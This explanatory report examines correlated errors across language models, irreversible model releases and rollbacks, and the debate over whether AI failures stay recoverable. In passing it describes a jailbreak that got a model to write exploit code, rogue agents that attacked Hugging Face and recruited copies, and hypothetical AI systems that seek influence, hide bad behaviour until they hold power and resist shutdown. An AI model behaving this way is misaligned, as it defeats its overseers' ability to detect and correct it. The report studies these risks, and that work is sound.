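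Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but a buyer who assumed that failures were independent would have expected more than twice the benefit.

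### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Researchers had found shared failures in commercial AI before chatbots became common. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 study of services that process images, text and speech. The researchers compared what happened to the same person across several services and found patterns of failure that testing each service separately would miss.

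Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors in language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of more than 350 models from two leaderboards, which publicly rank models by their scores on the same questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Rate if wrong answers were random |
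|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rates differ because a HELM question has three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of those ratings with their own. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. The method probably accounts for some of this correlation, because one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same way.

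The random rate is also a low standard for the leaderboards, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated test-takers will often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, and pairs of models still shared more errors than these estimates predicted. Their correction does not allow for some questions being harder than others for every model, so part of the excess may reflect difficulty alone. For a user, though, shared errors are just as much of a problem when the questions are too hard for both models.

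### Why the best models err most alike

Kim and colleagues found that two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more often. A buyer could therefore choose models that differ in company, architecture and size.

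Accuracy is more troublesome, because more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for company and other known similarities. On HELM, the fitted agreement rate is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points. Most buyers want the most accurate models, so if they choose two from the top of a leaderboard, the pair will tend to make the same mistakes.

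Two strong models can still be safer than two weak ones, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. The weak pair then gives the same wrong answer on 10% of all questions, and the strong pair on only 4%. But when both strong models are wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the error.

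Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared errors also make one model worse at supervising another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overrated models from its own company even more. Companies that use one AI system to monitor another should therefore test the monitor on cases that people have judged.

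Accurate models may make the same errors for several reasons. They may have learned from much the same text. They may also have mastered the easy questions, so the ones they still miss are mainly those with a tempting wrong option. Or the official answer may be wrong, and good models agree because they are right. In a later study, wrong official answers turned out to matter a great deal.

### The 67-model study and its correction

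In June 2026 Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, asked how often every available model is wrong at once. If nobody in a group has the right answer, no system that picks one member's answer can find it. Let β (beta) be the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Then

highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

Chen showed that the correlation between pairs of models cannot determine β, because groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but different chances of all failing together. The earlier formula for the variance needs only ρ, but finding out how often every supplier fails at once requires counting those occasions directly.

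One project gathered answers from 67 models by 21 providers and at first reported that all of them failed together on about 5% of the questions in a mathematics test. The project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew that result in September after an audit. Of the 17 questions that every model had seemed to miss, 16 had grading defects and one involved a cut-off answer. In some cases the official answer was in a form, such as "x=5", that the grading program could not match with any model's reply.

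| Test | Questions that every model missed, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | None |
| Graduate-level science, without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124, which reviewers found ambiguous |

Chen had fewer science questions after the audit because many of the originals could not be answered without their answer choices. Under the strictest grading rule, every model still failed the same four of the remaining 54 questions.

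The corrected study found no shared failures in 330 questions. By the rule of thumb for trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, so the study is good evidence that universal failure is rare on questions of this kind, but not that it never happens. It also shows how a faulty test can make every model appear to fail, as happened when the models were graded against an answer that none could match.

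The correction does not overturn Kim and colleagues' findings, because two models can often make the same mistake while one of the other 65 gets the answer right. A user still has to know which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote can also do badly because weak models outnumber a strong one, so voting makes more sense among models of similar quality.

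Agreement among models can also mislead. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) examined groups of three models answering medical questions and found that all three models agreed on many of the groups' high-risk errors. A doctor who checks only the cases where the models disagree would miss these errors.

### When everyone buys the best tool

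A different problem arises when many organisations all choose the same model, rather than one organisation using several. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that even without anything like a disease, the group's decisions can get worse while each organisation gains by adopting a more accurate tool.

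A small invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person, and only one of the many applicants is a star. Each firm is equally likely to choose first. A firm that relies on its own judgement identifies the star 50% of the time, independently of its rival. A hiring tool identifies the star 70% of the time, but if it misses the star for one firm, it does so for the other too. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the star.

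| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the tool | 52.5% | 35% |

The firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the star falls from 37.5% to 35%. The chance that either firm hires the star falls from 75% to 70%, because the firms no longer get two independent chances to spot the star. If one firm then gave up the tool alone, its own chance would fall further, to 32.5%.

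This result depends on the tool being only moderately better than the firms. If it found the star more than 75% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Kim and colleagues' simulated job market is consistent with this. Among the markets in which firms used language models, the firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest models from different companies. The newest models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed this.

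Job applicants had mixed results. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose among them.

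### From test questions to daily work

None of these studies tracked how models from different companies failed while doing the same real work over months. Knight and Leveson could estimate how much operation their tests represented. If a radar system meets an unusual event every ten minutes, a million tests represent about 20 years of service. Nobody can do the same for a leaderboard, because its questions were not drawn from any particular job.

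Models' mistakes in daily work could be more or less alike than the tests suggest. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, whereas an agent that can search, write programs or ask for help may go wrong in many ways. But two agents that read the same misleading document may make the same mistake even if their models are quite different. It is also unknown whether agents from different companies would recruit one another as readily as the copies in the Hugging Face attack did.

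Companies usually update their models on different days, so a bad update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 would ordinarily affect only one supplier. Using a second supplier is therefore likely to protect better against a bad update than against a misconception that both models learned from similar text.

Buyers can also look for models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of pairs of models' writing by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since two texts with more patterns in common compress into a smaller file. They then compared the same models' errors on unrelated test questions. The excess of shared errors was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most as among the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest and has not been tested on working agents, but an organisation can check more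 directly by counting the mistakes that two candidate models share on its own past cases before it pays for both.

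## Releases and harms that cannot be reversed

The developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back once other people have downloaded the parameters, as Microsoft learned with WizardLM-2 in April 2024.

### A model that Microsoft deleted too late

Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, on Monday 15 April 2024 and put parameters online for anyone to download. Microsoft deleted them within hours because the team had missed a required test for toxic output, such as insults and threats. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the researchers said they had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays an employee's account that every model needed approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board.

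By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One user uploaded the largest version to Hugging Face on 16 April. In July 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page still offered that copy and listed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though one server can account for many downloads. The page lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files, so Microsoft probably could not legally recall them either.

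Deleting the model somewhat faster would hardly have helped. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1-in-200 chance of posting a copy. Then

chance that at least one copy survives n downloads = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

The chance is about 99% after 1,000 downloads. To keep it below 50%, the developer would have to delete the model before the 139th download.

WizardLM-2 probably did little damage. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a 9,900-prompt test that the company commissioned after the withdrawal. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model that Microsoft's researchers had adapted. OctoAI was hosting WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, and the test did not cover more dangerous abilities such as hacking. But the copies would have been just as hard to recall if the model had had a serious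 problem that the missed test would have found.

This release was rushed in the strict sense, since the team skipped a test that its employer required. The team also worked quickly, releasing its model the week after Mistral released the underlying one. But the researchers blamed the omission on an oversight, and there is no evidence that they were trying to beat a rival.

Most users eventually lost interest in WizardLM-2 8x22B. According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) page, no company has served the model through OpenRouter's marketplace since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. Anyone who kept the files and has a powerful enough computer can still run it.

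### A model that Anthropic switched off in an evening

Anthropic withdrew a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, far more completely. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The government's order arrives |
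| 12 June, 9:59 pm | One developer's access ends |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access a little earlier or later, but the whole withdrawal seems to have taken an evening. The suspension lasted about 18 days, six times as long as the model had been available.

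The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that such a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and argued that under that standard no developer could release a new model.

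Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence.

Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, instead of retraining the model. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

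Users lost more than 18 days of access. The company admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will block about 200 harmless requests for every attack. The group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's score on its debugging test fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after access was restored, and blamed the many requests that now went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has verified the result.

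Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and only until 7 July, after which they would have to pay separately. After complaints, Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). From 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original limits to a shortage of computing power, so the suspension did not cause all of the disruption.

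Still, hardly anyone could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days as the Pentagon's users had on earlier versions of Claude.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a hosted model changes what it will do next, but not the actions it has already taken or the work it has already delivered. A rollback also does not affect copies that people have downloaded, as happened with WizardLM-2.

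A hospital can switch off a faulty AI tool in minutes, but that does not reverse any harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

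The doctors in this case at least had a chance to notice the infection themselves. An agent that sends emails, moves money or deletes files leaves less time for anyone to intervene. Some of its actions, such as a mistaken payment to a cooperative supplier, are easy to reverse, but publishing a password is not.

Work that a model has already delivered is harder to notice because it may keep functioning. Code that programmers merge into the shared version of a program stays there after they stop using the model that wrote it. This can be a lot of code. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, says that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, but gives no source.

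Suppose a company merges 200 changes a day from a model that puts a security hole in 1% of them. If the company recognises the fault after 30 days, it has 6,000 suspect changes, about 60 of them dangerous. At 15 minutes each, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, so the work may continue for weeks after the model is switched off. Removing all 6,000 would be quicker, but it would break anything that programmers have since built on the good ones. If the company didn't record which model version wrote which change, it has to search the whole program.

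### The case for learning from failures

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most failures to remain recoverable, mainly because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, for example to assess the risk of crime or child mistreatment, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

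They also expect organisations to try a system on less important work before trusting it with anything critical. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. A system that takes commands too literally would therefore fail early, when failure does little harm.

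The last part of their argument is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. They would place most defences outside the model. Filters can stop fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them, and financial controls can stop a bad payment. Resilience also includes preparation, such as early-warning systems and compulsory reporting of accidents.

In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan made clear that slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to adopt anything. They argue that safety from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. This narrows their original argument considerably, because delay then protects against only some of the harms AI can cause.

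In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument for releasing models step by step. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand more powerful AI and adapt to it, and that the company learns from real use what it could not have learned in a laboratory. Staged rollout gives one version to more and more people, whereas this policy limits how much more capable each new version is. It works if each model resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and if any failure is small enough to correct.

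OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at roughly today's level should spread everywhere with few new rules. But it also says that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might develop too fast for society to adapt in the usual way. In that case, OpenAI expects that ordinary regulation wouldn't help much either.

### The case that one failure may be final

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how gradual adoption could itself end in disaster. The essay's second half concerns AI systems that seek influence, meaning control over money, machines or decisions.

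- Developers train AI by rewarding good performance. A system that seeks influence may also perform well, because that is how it gets more responsibility, so good performance doesn't distinguish it from a system that only does its job.
- People hand over more and more work, until they could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at the same time.
- From then on, influence-seeking systems have less to gain by behaving well. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few to fail, which makes the crisis worse and leads others to fail too.

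Christiano called the result a correlated automation failure. In the formula used earlier, ρ was a fixed number, but in his account the correlation changes with circumstances. All the systems behave well for the same reason, and that reason can disappear for all of them at once. Years of good service would reveal very little about this correlation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, reach a more extreme conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument does not rely on a long period of growing dependence.

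- Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, without being able to choose its goals precisely or read them off afterwards. It is therefore likely to acquire goals they did not intend.
- A system much more capable than people could pursue those goals against human opposition, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
- Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to succeed at this. The first system strong enough is the first real test, and if the methods fail, nobody will be left to try again.

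They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

Slow adoption is a much better answer to Christiano's scenario than to the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Christiano's disaster requires a society that depends on automated systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares's requires only one sufficiently capable system that escapes its developer's control, perhaps before it has any customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less capable than that, but most of them ran a model that OpenAI had never released.

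### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Both sides can cite that attack. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a public account called the attack a "warning shot", and OpenAI took it seriously. In August two of its staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," as MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports. That response is how learning from failure should work. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs and took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, so people may not act in time on a warning that is plain in hindsight.

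People also disagree about what the warning meant. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *TIME* that the attack confirmed that AI is unpredictable and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. He wants the United States to ban training runs larger than those that produced the models involved. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could instead respond to the attack by asking for better isolation and monitoring.

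Christiano also wrote that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one, and governments may not accept expensive precautions without it. Small failures are also useful as warnings only if they have the same cause as the large one. The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, so investigators could study them. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had more power would give no such warning.

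Safety tests might reveal a system like that, depending on how good they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would misbehave once it could get away with it. Such a model passes the tests 90% of the time, and a trustworthy model always passes. After a pass,

chance that the model would misbehave = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%

The tests have barely changed the chance. If they caught nine in ten such models instead of one in ten, it would fall to about 1.1%.

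Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use better AI to help detect deception. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that more capable systems will be better at passing tests, and that developers still understand very little of what they see inside. Current models do not settle the disagreement, because none is capable enough for passing a test to support either side.

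### Whether people can keep correcting AI

So far developers have been able to switch off their own models. Anthropic removed Fable 5 in an evening, and OpenAI stopped the July agents, though it took nine days to find every version. The published accounts don't describe a model successfully resisting shutdown in either case. MINT Research mentions a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain American developers to keep the ability to switch off their models.

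Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model that could not win has little to gain from resisting, so its obedience is weak evidence of how a model that could win would behave. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that no experience with weaker models could count much against their view, which makes the view hard to test.

A system can also be corrected only if somebody notices that it is wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares this to chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams that paired a person with a computer, which for years could beat a computer alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the human partner contributed nothing. If the same happens in other fields, people will approve decisions they can no longer judge.

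Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example of chess but think that speed explains it. They argue that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to that limit. In reply, the forum post cites protein structures. It says human predictions had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, an improvement that speed can hardly explain.

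The protein example also slightly supports the other side. Laboratories can check a predicted structure by experiment even if nobody there could have predicted it. People can supervise a more capable system when checking an answer is easier than finding it, or when a simple rule is enough, such as never deleting a backup. They will have more trouble with a long military or business plan, whose faults may not show until it is under way.

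### Whether the first serious failure is survivable

The Flash Crash of May 2010 was a minor version of a correlated automation failure. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case as an example of regulation catching up with a new danger.

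The exchanges recovered from the Flash Crash because people still understood the market and the rest of the economy was working. Christiano could accept this, because his argument concerns a later time, when the systems needed for recovery might be failing too. The crash is good evidence that societies learn from failures they survive, but not that they will survive future ones.

Trial and error would be a poor method even if only a small share of failures were fatal. Suppose a society needs ten serious failures to learn how to manage advanced AI, and its chance of surviving each one is independent of the others.

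| Chance of surviving each failure | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers like these on the real risk, because they argue that there are no similar past events from which to estimate it. They call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled it out. According to the forum post, the danger is more like nuclear war, where observation cannot settle the risk in advance. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the research has to be finished before somebody builds the system.

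If the risk cannot be measured, one might still prefer to delay, because a delayed model can be released later. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, and its users' losses were annoying but mostly temporary. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to a reply to the article, he thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify government limits on what companies may release.

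In that reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that permanent limits would have serious drawbacks and would probably fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI depends on widely known techniques, and rivals can match the best models within months. They were especially wary of measures that act before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal procedures. The Fable 5 order, which came three weeks later, arguably did all three. In their 2025 essay, they had warned that if only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, more users will share the same weaknesses.

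Delay could also leave defenders without tools they need. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument holds only if the defensive models are trustworthy, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

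Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including better accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever side is right. They acknowledge an important exception in open-weight releases. They favour such releases because these spread defensive tools and reduce dependence on a few companies, but concede that they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can repeal a law and a company can withdraw a hosted model, but neither can recall parameters that thousands of people already have. It therefore makes sense to host the most capable models first and publish their parameters only after a long period of use, even though this delays the benefits of openness.
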